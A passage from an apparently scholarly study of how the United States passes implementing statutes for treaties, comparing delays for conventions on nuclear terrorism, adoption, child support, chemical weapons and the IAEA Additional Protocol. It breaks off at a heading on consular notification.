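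The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *International Convention for Suppression of Acts of Nuclear Terrorism* (2008) treated most of the convention as self-executing, except the parts on crimes, penalties and jurisdiction. Existing law already covered some of those parts, and the Justice Department had sent Congress a draft bill for the rest. The committee understood that the executive branch would not deposit the instrument of ratification until Congress passed the bill. The committee reported the treaty on 11 September 2008, and the Senate consented two weeks later.

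The Obama administration sent Congress its own proposal in March 2010 (Reif, 2015, *Obama Signs Nuclear Security Legislation*), but the bill did not become law until June 2015. It eventually covered four treaties: the convention, an amendment on protecting nuclear material, and two protocols on terrorism involving ships and offshore platforms. The administration had also asked for powers that none of the treaties required. Representative Bobby Scott said in a debate that the proposal would have made more conduct punishable by death, allowed wiretaps for the new crimes, and let the President conclude similar agreements later without Congress's approval (Congressional Record, 2013).

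Members of the House Judiciary Committee negotiated with the administration to remove these provisions. The Center for Public Integrity reported that the House took nearly four years to break its stalemate over wiretaps and the death penalty. The bill then moved quickly and passed. According to the *Digest for H.R. 5889* (2012), Representative Lamar Smith introduced it on 5 June 2012, and House leaders scheduled it for 26 June under a procedure that limits debate and requires a two-thirds vote.

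In the Senate, Charles Grassley, the senior Republican on the Judiciary Committee, wanted the death penalty and the wiretap powers put back. Patrick Leahy, the Democratic chairman, opposed the death penalty. A letter in the Washington Times (2012) objected that the House bill also left out authority to prosecute people who finance nuclear terrorists and contained a drafting error. An anonymous hold blocked the House bill, and Senate Democrats blocked a version with Grassley's changes. The bill expired when that Congress ended in January 2013.

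The House passed a new bill by 390 votes to 3 in May 2013, according to the Congressional Record's *Nuclear Terrorism Conventions Implementation and Safety of Maritime Navigation Act of 2013* (2013). U.S. Congress' *H.R. 1073* (2013) shows that the Senate referred it to the Judiciary Committee on 21 May, but the Senate never passed it, and it expired too. The House Judiciary Committee Democrats' *Conyers, Goodlatte, Jackson Lee, and Sensenbrenner Introduce Bill* (2015) announced the next attempt in February 2015. This time the House committee added the treaty provisions to the USA Freedom Act, a bill on telephone surveillance that Congress was under pressure to pass because parts of the Patriot Act were about to expire. The House approved it by 338 votes to 88 and the Senate by 67 to 32, and President Obama signed it on the night of 2 June.

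PBS reported that it was unclear exactly why the Senate had taken so long. The death penalty is the best-supported explanation. In December 2015, when Grassley tried to add the missing provisions to the new law, Leahy (2015) said in *Statement of Senator Patrick Leahy* that negotiators had left out the death penalty because House leaders told them they could not pass it. He was willing to accept the wiretap provision and one on material support for terrorism. At the same meeting, Grassley (2015) argued in *Prepared Statement by Senator Chuck Grassley of Iowa* that similar terrorism crimes already carried the death penalty and that both the Bush and Obama administrations had asked for the omitted provisions.

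Neither senator objected to joining the treaties. The convention requires only "appropriate penalties", so the United States could have ratified it whichever senator's bill passed. The enacted statute allows sentences of up to life imprisonment. Russia, China, India and the United Kingdom ratified the convention before the United States did. A former adviser to the energy secretary told PBS that the American failure to ratify was an embarrassment.

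Ratification itself went quickly. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2016) lists the deposit dates as 31 July 2015 for the nuclear material amendment, 28 August for the two maritime protocols and 30 September for the nuclear terrorism convention. The convention took effect for the United States on 30 October, according to the United Nations' *International Convention for the Suppression of Acts of Nuclear Terrorism* (2015).

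### Intercountry adoption: a fast statute and slow regulations

On 18 September 2000, the House passed a bill to carry out the Hague Convention on Intercountry Adoption, which sets common safeguards for adoptions between countries. The Senate passed the bill and consented to the treaty on 20 September, and President Clinton signed the bill on 6 October. The United States deposited its instrument of ratification more than seven years later, on 12 December 2007.

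The Congressional Research Service's *Hague Convention on Intercountry Adoption* (2008) quotes the Senate's condition that the President not deposit the instrument of ratification until the statute was enacted and the United States was "able to carry out all the obligations of the Convention". Ratification therefore depended on the State Department's preparations as well as on the statute.

Those preparations took a long time because of how Congress had designed the system. The convention requires each country to have a central authority for adoptions. The State Department became the American one, but Congress let private agencies perform many of its functions, and someone had to check those agencies. The department had to write standards for them, then choose organizations to act as accreditors, then prepare those organizations to process applications and complaints before they could examine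 the agencies. It also had to staff a new office and build a computer system to track cases. Only state law had previously governed adoptions within the United States, so the department had no federal system to build on.

The department published its proposed accreditation rules in September 2003 and the final rules on 15 February 2006, more than five years after the statute. Accrediting the agencies and finishing the other remaining work took most of the next two years. The State Department's *Deposit of Instrument of Ratification by the United States* (2007) records that the President signed the instrument on 16 November 2007 and that the convention would take effect for the United States on 1 April 2008.

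The act's accreditation sections took effect early, which allowed the department to begin work before the treaty took effect, though the work was still slow. If the President had ratified the treaty in October 2000, the United States would have had an obligation to other countries to run a working system several years before it had one.

### Child support: waiting for the states

The Hague Child Support Convention of 2007 helps a parent in one country collect support from a parent in another. The U.S. Senate's *Treaties Approved by the Senate During the Current Congress* (2010) gives 29 September 2010 as the date of consent. The House passed bills to implement the convention in 2012 and 2013, but the version that became law was part of a larger act on sex trafficking and foster care. Congress passed that act in September 2014, and President Obama signed it on 29 September, exactly four years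 after the Senate's vote.

Even then the United States could not ratify, because state courts and agencies handle child support under state law. In 2008 the Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model laws for the states, had revised its model law on interstate child support to match the convention. Every state needed to adopt the revision, because otherwise a foreign parent's rights would have depended on which state the other parent lived in.

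The Supreme Court has held that Congress cannot order state legislatures to pass laws or state officials to run a federal program, but it can attach conditions to the money it gives states. The 2014 act required each state to adopt the revised model law, in most cases during its 2015 legislative session, or risk losing the federal money that pays for most of its child support program.

Idaho nearly refused to pass the bill. In April 2015 a committee of its House of Representatives rejected it by 9 votes to 8, after some members argued that it might oblige Idaho courts to enforce judgments based on Islamic law. The vote threatened to delay a treaty that the U.S. Senate had approved five years earlier. Idaho also stood to lose tens of millions of dollars and access to the federal systems it used to trace parents who owed support. The governor called a special session in May, and the legislature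 passed the bill.

The United States deposited its instrument of ratification on 7 September 2016, almost two years after the federal statute, and the convention took effect for it on 1 January 2017. The states acted quickly largely because of the federal money. Where states receive no such funding, Congress would have less leverage over them and would have to pass a federal law that overrides state law and have federal officials carry it out.

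### The Basel Convention: no statute at all

The United States signed the Basel Convention in March 1990, and the Senate consented on 11 August 1992. Existing law already required American companies that export hazardous waste to notify the government and obtain the importing country's consent, which is part of what the convention requires. But the convention also covers household waste and the ash from burning it, which federal hazardous waste law largely leaves out. It also requires an exporting country to stop a shipment if the country has reason to believe the waste will not be handled safely, and to take waste back in some cases when the buyer does not complete the deal. The State Department says the United States lacks the statutory authority to do everything the convention requires.

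Members of Congress introduced several bills in the early 1990s, but none passed. Some stayed close to the treaty, while others would have restricted waste exports much further. Agreement became harder in 1995, when the parties to the treaty adopted an amendment banning hazardous waste exports from richer countries to poorer ones. Some environmental groups oppose joining the convention without the amendment, and many exporters oppose the amendment.

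Staying out of the convention limits US waste trade, because its parties generally may not trade the wastes it covers with countries that have not joined. But the convention allows separate agreements with outsiders, and the United States has used these to continue its waste trade with Canada, Mexico and other wealthy countries. These agreements probably explain part of the delay, since the companies with the most to lose from exclusion can still do much of their business. The Senate's consent remains valid after 34 years, so if Congress ever passed the implementing statute, the President could ratify the convention without seeking the Senate's consent again.

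### Two treaties that moved quickly

Under the Marrakesh Treaty of 2013, people and organizations do not need the copyright owner's permission to make books in formats such as braille and audio for readers who are blind or have similar disabilities, or to send the copies across borders. The Senate consented to the treaty on 28 June 2018 and passed the implementing bill the same day. The House passed the bill in September, and the President signed it on 9 October. The United States deposited its instrument of ratification on 8 February 2019, and the treaty took effect for the country on 8 May.

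American copyright law had contained a similar exception since 1996, so the statute needed only modest changes. No agency had to build a licensing system, and the states did not have to act. Publishers and organizations for the blind had also agreed on the wording before the Senate voted. The process looks slower when measured from October 2013, when the United States signed the treaty, because the President did not send it to the Senate until February 2016. Much of the kind of bargaining that delayed the nuclear terrorism bill after Senate consent took place before consent in this case.

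Congress passed the statute to carry out the Kigali Amendment before the United States ratified it. The amendment, adopted in 2016, extends the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer to hydrofluorocarbons, gases used in refrigerators and air conditioners that strongly warm the climate. On 27 December 2020, as part of a large spending law, Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency to cut production and use of these gases by 85 percent over about 15 years. The agency issued its main rules in the autumn of 2021. President Biden sent the amendment to the Senate that November, and the Senate consented by 69 votes to 27 on 21 September 2022. The United States deposited its instrument of ratification 40 days later.

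Passing the statute first gave the House a say before the treaty reached the Senate, and it let senators see the rules working before they voted in 2022. The risk was that the statute would have stayed in force even if the Senate had rejected the amendment. American manufacturers accepted that risk because many had already invested in replacement gases and wanted a single national timetable whatever happened to the treaty. An industry that opposed regulation would have had good reason to resist a domestic law passed before any international obligation existed.

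### The intervals compared

The table shows the time from the Senate's consent to three later dates, rounded to the nearest month. It includes the Genocide and Torture Conventions and two inspection treaties, the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Additional Protocol with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). A statute's date is the day the President signed it.

| Treaty | Senate consent | Statute | Deposit | Months to statute | Months to deposit | Months to entry into force |
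|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genocide Convention | 19 Feb 1986 | 4 Nov 1988 | 25 Nov 1988 | 33 | 33 | 36 |
| Convention against Torture | 27 Oct 1990 | 30 Apr 1994 | 21 Oct 1994 | 42 | 48 | 49 |
| Basel Convention | 11 Aug 1992 | None | None | 410 so far | 410 so far | 410 so far |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 24 Apr 1997 | 21 Oct 1998 | 25 Apr 1997 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Hague Adoption Convention | 20 Sep 2000 | 6 Oct 2000 | 12 Dec 2007 | 1 | 87 | 90 |
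| IAEA Additional Protocol | 31 Mar 2004 | 18 Dec 2006 | 6 Jan 2009 (by notification) | 33 | 57 | 57 |
| Nuclear terrorism convention | 25 Sep 2008 | 2 Jun 2015 | 30 Sep 2015 | 80 | 84 | 85 |
| Hague Child Support Convention | 29 Sep 2010 | 29 Sep 2014 | 7 Sep 2016 | 48 | 71 | 75 |
| Marrakesh Treaty | 28 Jun 2018 | 9 Oct 2018 | 8 Feb 2019 | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| Kigali Amendment | 21 Sep 2022 | 27 Dec 2020 | 31 Oct 2022 | 21 before consent | 1 | 4 |

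These ten treaties were chosen, most of them because their timing was unusual or their statutes made heavy demands, so an average of the columns would not be a fair estimate for the next treaty. The table also leaves out treaties that needed no statute.

The delays came at different stages. For the nuclear terrorism convention, Congress argued over the bill for 80 of the 84 months before deposit. For the adoption convention, almost the whole wait came after the statute passed. The Child Support Convention and the Additional Protocol each took about two years after their statutes passed, so an estimate based only on votes in Congress could be wrong by years.

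Six of the nine statutes passed as parts of larger bills. The torture statute was in a State Department authorization act, the chemical weapons statute in a spending law, and the Additional Protocol statute in an act on nuclear trade with India. The nuclear terrorism, child support and Kigali provisions were also in larger bills. Only the genocide, adoption and Marrakesh statutes passed on their own. Congressional leaders seldom consider a treaty bill important enough for days of floor time, so its sponsors often have to wait for a more important bill to attach it to, and they have little control over when one will come.

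## Two inspection treaties, one ratified before its statute and one after

In most of the cases so far, the United States stayed out of a treaty while Congress worked on the bill. It ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, however, 18 months before it had a statute, and for about three years it could not give the treaty's inspection body the required information about its chemical companies. When the Senate consented to another inspection treaty in 2004, the Additional Protocol with the IAEA, the executive branch waited to ratify it until it had both a statute and regulations. Both treaties require private companies to report on their work and admit foreign inspectors, so they allow a rough comparison between ratifying first and waiting.

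The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids its parties to make, keep or use chemical weapons and requires them to destroy any they have. It also covers ordinary industry, because some chemicals used to make pesticides, plastics and medicines can go into weapons. The treaty sorts the chemicals of most concern into three schedules. Schedule 1 contains nerve agents such as sarin and other chemicals with little peaceful use. Schedule 2 chemicals have some commercial uses, but companies do not make them in large quantities. Schedule 3 chemicals, such as phosgene, may be large commercial products. Each government must declare the plants that handle these chemicals above certain amounts. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) then visit some of the plants to check the declarations. Any party can also request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to any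 place in another party's territory where it suspects a violation.

### The deadline of 29 April 1997

Under Article XXI, in the text published by the OPCW, the treaty would enter into force 180 days after the 65th country deposited its instrument of ratification. Hungary became the 65th on 31 October 1996, so the treaty would take effect on 29 April 1997 whether or not the Senate approved it.

A country that deposited its instrument later would become a party 30 days after the deposit. The first conference of all the parties had to open by 29 May, so a country that deposited on 30 April would have joined on 30 May and missed the opening, even if the organizers had chosen the last permitted date. The conference in fact ran from 6 to 23 May.

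The first conference elected the 41 members of the Executive Council, which runs the organization between conferences, and appointed the Director-General. It also had to consider the inspection guidelines that a preparatory commission had drafted. Article VIII reserves the jobs of inspectors and other professional and clerical staff for citizens of the parties, so Americans could not have held them while their country stayed out of the treaty.

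If the United States had joined late, it would have had no vote for a period, and other countries would already have settled rules and appointments. But its loss of influence would have been temporary. The treaty gives ten Council seats to Western and similar countries, and five of those normally go to the countries with the most significant chemical industries. The United States could have expected one of the five soon after joining, since the first Council members served for one or two years.

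The Senate had received the treaty in November 1993. Bowman (2003), in *Chemical Weapons Convention*, an issue brief written for Congress, counted 13 committee hearings. Supporters called off a floor vote planned for September 1996 because they were not sure of winning. In 1997 the White House and key senators negotiated a resolution with 33 conditions and agreed on 28 of them. The Senate struck out the other five by roll-call votes, including some that would have barred deposit until Russia and other countries suspected of having chemical weapons had joined. It then consented by 74 votes to 26 on 24 April, and the United States deposited its instrument the next day. (Bowman dates the ratification to 25 May, probably a slip for April, since a deposit in May would have come too late for founding membership.)

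None of the 28 agreed conditions, as Bowman summarizes them, required the President to wait for the implementing statute. Senators knew how to write such a requirement, since some of the rejected conditions tied deposit to other events. But waiting for a statute would have meant missing the deadline, because Congress was not going to pass a long bill on industrial inspections in five days.

### When the industry declarations fell due

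Article VI of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires each party to make its initial declaration on chemicals and facilities within 30 days of entry into force. The *Annex on Implementation and Verification* repeats this limit for Schedule 2 chemicals. *Declaration Requirements of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tanzman and Kellman, 2000) gives the same limit for initial declarations under all three schedules and for other chemical plants. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Issues Chemical Industry Regulation* contradicts the treaty text by putting the U.S. deadline for declaring commercial chemical plants in July 1997, three months after the treaty took effect.

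The three-month figure may come from another part of the treaty. Parties have 90 days to close their weapons factories and 90 days after the end of each calendar year to report on that year's industrial activity. The initial American industry declaration was due on 29 May 1997, and the breach began the next day.

The United States sent a declaration in May 1997, but Leklem (1998), in *At One Year, CWC Progress Tempered by Limited Transparency*, reported that it left out commercial facilities because Congress had not passed the statute. The government could carry out the parts of the treaty that concerned its own property without the statute. The President could order the Army to admit inspectors to its depots, but he had no such power over a privately owned pesticide plant. In the first year, inspectors carried out about 60 inspections at American sites, including first visits to 35 military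 or government-related facilities, and continuously monitored three sites where the Army destroyed chemical weapons.

### A bill that both chambers supported

The Senate passed the implementing bill unanimously on 23 May 1997, six days before the declaration was due. If the House had passed the same text in June, the breach might have lasted only as long as the agencies needed to write their rules. Instead, a House committee attached the bill, word for word, to a bill to impose sanctions on foreign companies that helped Iran build missiles. The House passed the combined bill by voice vote on 12 November.

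The sanctions would have fallen largely on Russian companies while the Clinton administration was trying to persuade Russia to tighten its export controls. The Senate therefore put off the combined bill during the winter. In April 1998 Trent Lott, the Republican majority leader, asked the Senate to schedule it for late May. The Office of Management and Budget told Congress that the administration supported the treaty provisions but strongly opposed combining them with the sanctions, and that the President's senior advisers would recommend a veto.

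The Senate passed the combined bill anyway on 22 May, with a change to the sanctions. The House accepted the change on 9 June by 392 votes to 22, according to Voteview's *105th Congress > House > Vote 839* (1998). Clinton vetoed the bill two weeks later. In his *Message to the House of Representatives Returning Without Approval Legislation* (1998), he objected mainly to the sanctions, arguing that the bill set too low a standard of evidence for punishing a company and would penalize shipping a few grams of aluminum powder as heavily as a major sale. He also admitted that the United States had "not yet fully carried out its obligations" under the chemical treaty, and asked Congress to pass a separate bill implementing it without further delay. Until Congress did so, the government could not declare the relevant activities at commercial plants, according to the Arms Control Association's *Clinton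 Vetoes Bill With CWC Provision* (1998).

Congress never overrode the veto, although 392 votes was far more than two-thirds of the House. In October 1998 the House put the text the Senate had passed in May 1997, again without amendment, into a large spending law. Bowman says the President signed it on 20 October, but the Commerce Department's *Chemical Weapons Convention regulations* give the correct date of enactment, 21 October.

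The chemical weapons bill thus became law 17 months after the Senate first passed it, with its text unchanged. It stalled because of an argument about Russia and Iran, whereas the nuclear terrorism bill had stalled because lawmakers disagreed about what to put in it. The United States was already in breach of the chemical weapons treaty, so the President urgently needed the bill, and House members may have thought that attaching the sanctions to it would make them harder to veto.

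The delay did not improve the bill either. Some of the treaty's supporters disliked provisions that the Senate Judiciary Committee had added, and they hoped to remove them when House and Senate negotiators met to agree on a final text. The House adopted the Senate's text unchanged, so that meeting never took place.

### The rest of the delay

The statute gave the government power to collect information from companies, but agencies still had to write the rules. Clinton did not assign them their tasks until 25 June 1999, eight months after he signed the law. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *About the CWC*, his executive order gave the Commerce Department authority to issue regulations for industry. The department published a draft in July and final regulations on 30 December. The Arms Control Association blamed the delay partly on wrangling between agencies.

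Companies then had until 30 March 2000 to report to the Commerce Department. The United States planned to send the OPCW its declarations for Schedule 1 and 2 facilities by 28 April 2000, which was 1,065 days after the treaty's deadline. It expected inspections to begin in May and left the remaining declarations for later.

Congress took the first 18 of the 36 months between the treaty's entry into force and that planned date. The executive branch then took eight months to issue the order and six to write the regulations, and allowed four more for gathering the data.

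The United States would still have breached the treaty if it had waited only for the statute. If it had deposited its instrument of ratification on 21 October 1998, the treaty would have taken effect for it on 20 November, and the industry declarations would have been due on 20 December. At the agencies' actual pace, the declarations would have been 16 months late. To comply on time, the United States would have had to delay the deposit until its rules were in force and the companies were ready to report.

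If the United States had waited to ratify until 30 March 2000, when the companies' reports were due, the treaty would have taken effect for it on 29 April 2000. That happened to be the first day on which parties had to stop trading Schedule 2 chemicals with countries outside the treaty. By waiting until it could comply, the United States would have missed three years of membership but just avoided the trade ban. This assumes that Congress and the agencies would have worked at the same speed if the country had not been in breach.

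### What the breach cost

Many other countries were also behind. By the end of April 1998, only 78 of the treaty's 108 parties had submitted declarations, nearly half of them late. Officials called the American position "technical non-compliance" to distinguish missing paperwork from hidden weapons. Even so, one American official told Leklem that it was "more than embarrassing" because it weakened the country's ability to question others. José Bustani, the OPCW's first Director-General, said everyone expected the United States to set the example and warned that other parties would not tolerate the delay forever.

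Leklem wrote that the United States had a harder time pressing Iran and India for answers because its own declarations were missing, in breach of the treaty. Iran had not declared its chemical weapons activities, and the American government suspected that it had a stockpile. India had submitted a declaration, but it did not mention nerve agents that American officials suspected India could produce.

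This was a political difficulty, because American diplomats would have been asking Iran for a declaration while their own government's was incomplete. The treaty still allowed the United States to act. Article IX gives every party the right to request a challenge inspection, even if its own declaration is late. The other parties can vote to restrict a country's rights if it ignores a request to correct a breach, but they did not do this to the United States.

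The evidence for lost influence comes mainly from officials and supporters of the treaty, who had reason to emphasize the harm because they wanted Congress to act. Leklem also relayed a report that several countries had resisted pressure to speed up their own ratifications because of the American delay. He did not name the countries, and they might have found another excuse without it.

The effect on the OPCW's work is easier to establish. The OPCW had expected the American declarations earlier and had scheduled inspections at American plants for 1999. When it became clear that the American breach would prevent these inspections, the OPCW moved some of them to countries that had complied with the treaty. Governments there objected that their chemical companies were receiving more inspections than American ones.

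Even with the regulations, the Commerce Department said it lacked the money and staff to host as many inspections as the OPCW wanted, according to the Arms Control Association. The department also planned to receive only one team at a time and to leave at least a week between industry inspections, partly to protect trade secrets.

Despite these drawbacks, the United States became a founding member and took part in the treaty's first decisions. Its ratification may also have helped to bring in Russia, which had the world's largest declared stockpile and ratified in November 1997. In *Stay the Course on Chemical Weapons Ban*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, the arms control researcher Amy Smithson argued that the treaty would have been seriously undermined without American participation. Her argument supports the decision to join, but it does not show how much the United States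 gained by joining in April 1997, because it would still have participated if it had joined in 1998 or 2000.

### What the Act supplied

The *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998* named the State Department as the national authority, the office through which each party to the convention deals with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). It also required the government to write regulations making companies keep records, allow access to them and submit reports. The government could demand only the minimum information the OPCW needed.

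To carry out the treaty's ban, the Act made it a federal crime to make, acquire, keep or use chemical weapons. Federal law already punished their use, but the treaty required parties to forbid all of these activities. The Act repealed the older, narrower crime.

The rules on inspections had to comply with the Fourth Amendment, which protects people and businesses against unreasonable searches. Under the Act, the government first asks for consent from the plant's owner or manager, who may refuse "for any reason or no reason". If the owner or manager refuses a routine inspection, the government asks a judge for an administrative warrant. It must show, among other things, that the treaty is in force for the United States, that the plant has to report data under the Act, and that the OPCW chose the plant by the treaty's procedures. It does not need to show that the company has done anything wrong.

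This is also why the Act could not produce routine inspections by itself. The duty to report data depended on regulations that did not exist until the end of 1999. Until then, if an owner had refused consent, the government could not have made the showing required for a routine warrant.

For a challenge inspection without consent, the government needs a criminal search warrant, and the judge must find probable cause to believe that someone has broken or is breaking the law. A foreign government's suspicion might not meet that test. The OPCW may also give only 12 hours' notice before its inspectors reach the country, so officials would have little time to gather evidence. Still, a judge's refusal would not necessarily put the United States in breach, because the treaty's annex on verification allows a party to consider its constitutional limits on searches when giving inspectors access.

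Willfully obstructing an inspection the law authorizes can bring a civil penalty of up to $25,000, and each further day counts as a separate violation. Failing to keep records or submit reports can bring a penalty of up to $5,000. For knowing violations, a court can also impose a criminal fine and up to a year in prison.

Congress gave companies several protections for their trade secrets. The government may not release confidential business information under the Freedom of Information Act, and an official who willfully leaks it can go to prison for up to five years. An FBI agent accompanies each inspection team, but employees of the federal environmental and workplace safety agencies may not. A company can sue the United States if an inspector takes or reveals its secrets. Once the company makes an initial showing, the government has to disprove the claim. Critics, according to Bowman, told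 Congress that this made it too easy to bring unfounded claims.

### Refusing an inspection

The most disputed part of the Act allows the President to deny a request to inspect any facility in the United States if he determines that the inspection may threaten national security. The treaty gives him no such power. Under Article IX, each party "shall permit" challenge inspections and must provide access within the site. The Executive Council can stop an inspection it considers frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty's scope, but only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so, and the country facing inspection cannot vote.

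The treaty also forbids reservations to its articles, so the United States could not have ratified it on the condition that the President might refuse inspections. The Act gave him that power under American law, but it could not change the country's obligations to the other parties.

Supporters of the provision wanted to protect military and intelligence sites from inspectors who might be looking for something other than chemical weapons. The treaty already allows a party to protect sensitive installations and information unrelated to chemical weapons, for example by covering equipment or closing files. These measures limit what inspectors see after they arrive, but they do not permit a government to keep inspectors out. Smithson added that the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and the chemical industry had all accepted the treaty's inspection rules because of these protections.

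A better defense is that the Act does not require the President to refuse an inspection, so the United States breaches its inspection duties only if he turns inspectors away. Clinton administration officials disliked the provision, but they told Leklem that it was not a "treaty buster" because no one was likely to use or test it. They were right for the treaty's first 25 years, during which no party requested a challenge inspection.

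Critics replied that the provision could do harm even if it was never used, because other countries might copy it. Smithson predicted that other countries would "surely exploit" such loopholes and that the United States would suffer when another government refused an American request. In November 2003, the Congressional Research Service's *Chemical Weapons Convention* still described imitation as a possibility and named no country that had refused an inspection on this ground. The critics are nevertheless right that if a President ever used the power to block a valid challenge inspection, the United States would be in breach and the Act would be no excuse.

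### Keeping samples in the country

The Act also forbids sending samples collected in an inspection to a laboratory outside the United States. This rule began as one of the Senate's conditions in April 1997. Under the treaty, inspectors should analyze samples on the spot where possible, but they can also send them to OPCW-approved laboratories, which may be in other countries.

The ban's supporters wanted to protect trade secrets and military information, since a sample can reveal how a company makes a product. Smithson accepted that inspectors would rarely need an outside laboratory, because they carry their own equipment, but she argued that in those rare cases the detailed analysis might determine whether a country had cheated. The Congressional Research Service reported a related objection that keeping all analysis inside the inspected country weakens other parties' confidence in the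 result.

The sample ban is easier to defend than the President's power to refuse an inspection. The treaty forbids reservations to its articles but allows reservations to its annexes if they are compatible with the treaty's purpose. The rules on samples are in an annex. The United States stated the condition when it deposited its instrument, so other parties knew about it from the start. The ban also allows analysis at the plant or at an approved American laboratory. Whether the ban is compatible with the treaty's purpose depends on how much the parties need a laboratory outside the inspected country's control. If every party adopted the same rule, a government suspected of cheating could insist that laboratories in its own country test the evidence.

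### Smaller conflicts

Critics also objected to limits on routine inspections and reporting, though the Act's wording is narrower than some descriptions suggest. Leklem wrote that the bill allowed only one inspection a year at a Schedule 2 or 3 plant, while the treaty allows two. Under the enacted text, a judge may issue a warrant if the plant has not had "more than 1 routine inspection" that year. Read literally, this allows a second inspection. The limit also applies only to warrants, so it does not apply when the owner consents.

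Bowman described another provision as exempting both unscheduled organic chemicals and incidental by-products from reporting and inspection. It was meant mainly to spare paper manufacturers. Critics feared that it would stop inspectors from testing waste streams, a way to learn what a plant makes without examining its equipment. But under the Act, the exemption covers only a substance that is both an unscheduled organic chemical and an accidental by-product that goes out with the waste. A company could not use it for a scheduled chemical in its waste, or for an unscheduled one that it made on purpose.

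### The Additional Protocol

The Additional Protocol gives the IAEA more information and access than its older inspection agreements, which concentrated on declared nuclear material. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret nuclear weapons program alongside its declared facilities. Under the protocol, a country also reports on activities such as uranium mining, certain nuclear research and the manufacture of enrichment equipment, and inspectors can visit more places at short notice.

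The United States had no duty to accept these inspections. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require any country to adopt the Additional Protocol. It requires countries without nuclear weapons to accept the IAEA's older inspections, but exempts the United States and the four other countries it recognizes as having such weapons. The American government had voluntarily opened civilian nuclear facilities to the IAEA since 1980, partly to show other countries that inspections would not put their companies at a disadvantage. It signed its own version of the protocol in June 1998 for much the same reason. That month, Clinton vetoed a bill that would have enacted the statute to carry out the already ratified chemical treaty.

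President George W. Bush sent the protocol to the Senate in 2002, and the Senate consented on 31 March 2004. Congress passed the implementing statute in December 2006 as part of the act on nuclear trade with India. Like the chemical weapons statute, it provided for company reports, protection of confidential information, warrants when an owner refused consent, and penalties. Bush assigned tasks to the agencies by executive order in February 2008, and the Commerce Department issued its final regulations on 31 October. The executive branch completed ratification only after these steps.

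The protocol entered into force on the day the IAEA received written notice that the United States had met its legal requirements, which the American government sent on 6 January 2009. No other country's ratification could bring the protocol into force, and the United States did not risk losing a place at a founding conference by waiting. The United States then had 180 days to submit its first declaration, compared with 30 days under the chemical treaty.

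The protocol's agreed text also covers national security. The United States may exclude the IAEA from activities of "direct national security significance" and from related places and information. Elsewhere, it can limit what inspectors see to protect sensitive information. American officials who use the exclusion properly are complying with the agreement, whereas a President who blocked a challenge inspection by relying on the chemical weapons statute would be breaking the treaty.

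The exclusion weakens inspections because the United States decides for itself which activities qualify, and the IAEA cannot easily question a decision about information it may not see. The harm is limited because the inspectors were not trying to find out whether the United States had nuclear weapons. A similar clause would do more harm in the chemical treaty, under which every party promises to have no chemical weapons after a period for destroying them. A country without nuclear weapons could not have obtained such a broad exclusion from the IAEA.

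### What the two treaties show about waiting

The United States took many of the same steps for both treaties, but in a different order. The table shows how long before or after entry into force it took each step.

| Step | Chemical Weapons Convention | Additional Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Entry into force for the United States | 29 Apr 1997 | 6 Jan 2009 |
| Statute | 18 months after | 25 months before |
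| Executive order | 26 months after | 11 months before |
| Commerce Department regulations | 32 months after | 2 months before |
| First industry declarations due | 1 month after | 6 months after |

The government had the legal power to collect reports from companies before it had any obligations to the IAEA under the protocol. Under the chemical treaty, the first deadline came 17 months before the statute and 31 months before the regulations. The comparison supports waiting for both the statute and the regulations before ratifying a treaty that requires data from private companies soon after it takes effect.

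Waiting also kept the IAEA from using its new powers in the United States until the protocol took effect, almost five years after the Senate consented to it in March 2004. This probably mattered less than a similar delay to the chemical treaty would have, because the United States was accepting the protocol mainly as an example to other countries. It had asked those countries to accept the stricter inspections while its own remained on hold.

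The United States took longer to prepare for the protocol than for the chemical treaty. The Commerce Department issued its regulations 55 months after the Senate consented to the protocol, compared with 32 months for the chemical treaty. Supporters of early ratification could argue that the breach put useful pressure on Congress and the agencies. The aviation treaties of the 1970s are evidence against this, since Congress took years to legislate after the United States had joined them.

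Two cases cannot settle that question. The Senate passed the chemical weapons bill unanimously before the first industry deadline, so its later progress depended on the dispute over Iran and on finding a spending law that could include it. The protocol statute waited for a bill on trade with India. Different Presidents and Congresses handled the two treaties, and the agencies preparing for the protocol could learn from the experience with chemical plants. Any of these differences could explain part of the gap between 32 and 55 months.

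The executive branch also did not choose freely between the two approaches. In April 1997 it had five days between the Senate's vote and the treaty's entry into force, and if it had waited, the United States would have lost its place at the first conference. In 2009 it could choose the date. If the chemical treaty had contained the protocol's entry clause, Clinton could have waited without losing that place. But a treaty among more than a hundred countries could hardly let each one delay the treaty's start until its legislature was ready.

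## Treaties ratified with no statute in place, from consular notification to biological weapons

The Nixon administration ratified the Vienna Convention on Consular Relations in 1969 after telling the Senate that the treaty needed no statute, whereas the Clinton administration ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention knowing that it needed one. The consular convention requires police to tell arrested foreigners that they may have their consulates informed. American police have often failed to do so, and the International Court of Justice ruled against the United States over such failures in 2001 and 2004. Two treaties of the 1970s, on biological weapons and aircraft sabotage, also bound the country before Congress eventually passed a statute for each.

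### The duty in Article 36

Countries keep consulates abroad partly to help their citizens there, including those in jail. The Congressional Research Service's 2004 overview *Vienna Convention on Consular Relations* explains that custom and treaties between pairs of countries governed this work until governments agreed on common rules in 1963.

Under Article 36 of the convention, authorities who arrest a foreigner, hold him for trial or detain him in any other way must tell him "without delay" that he has the right to have his consulate informed. If he asks, they must also inform the consulate without delay. Consular officers may then visit him, write to him and arrange for a lawyer, unless he objects. Each country applies these rights under its own laws, but those laws must give full effect to the purposes of the article.

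A police officer can give this information in less than a minute, and it can help some prisoners a great deal. A consul can explain an unfamiliar legal system, find a better lawyer, and help obtain documents and witnesses from the prisoner's own country. In a death penalty case, school or medical records from home may persuade a jury to spare the prisoner's life.

### What the Senate heard in 1969

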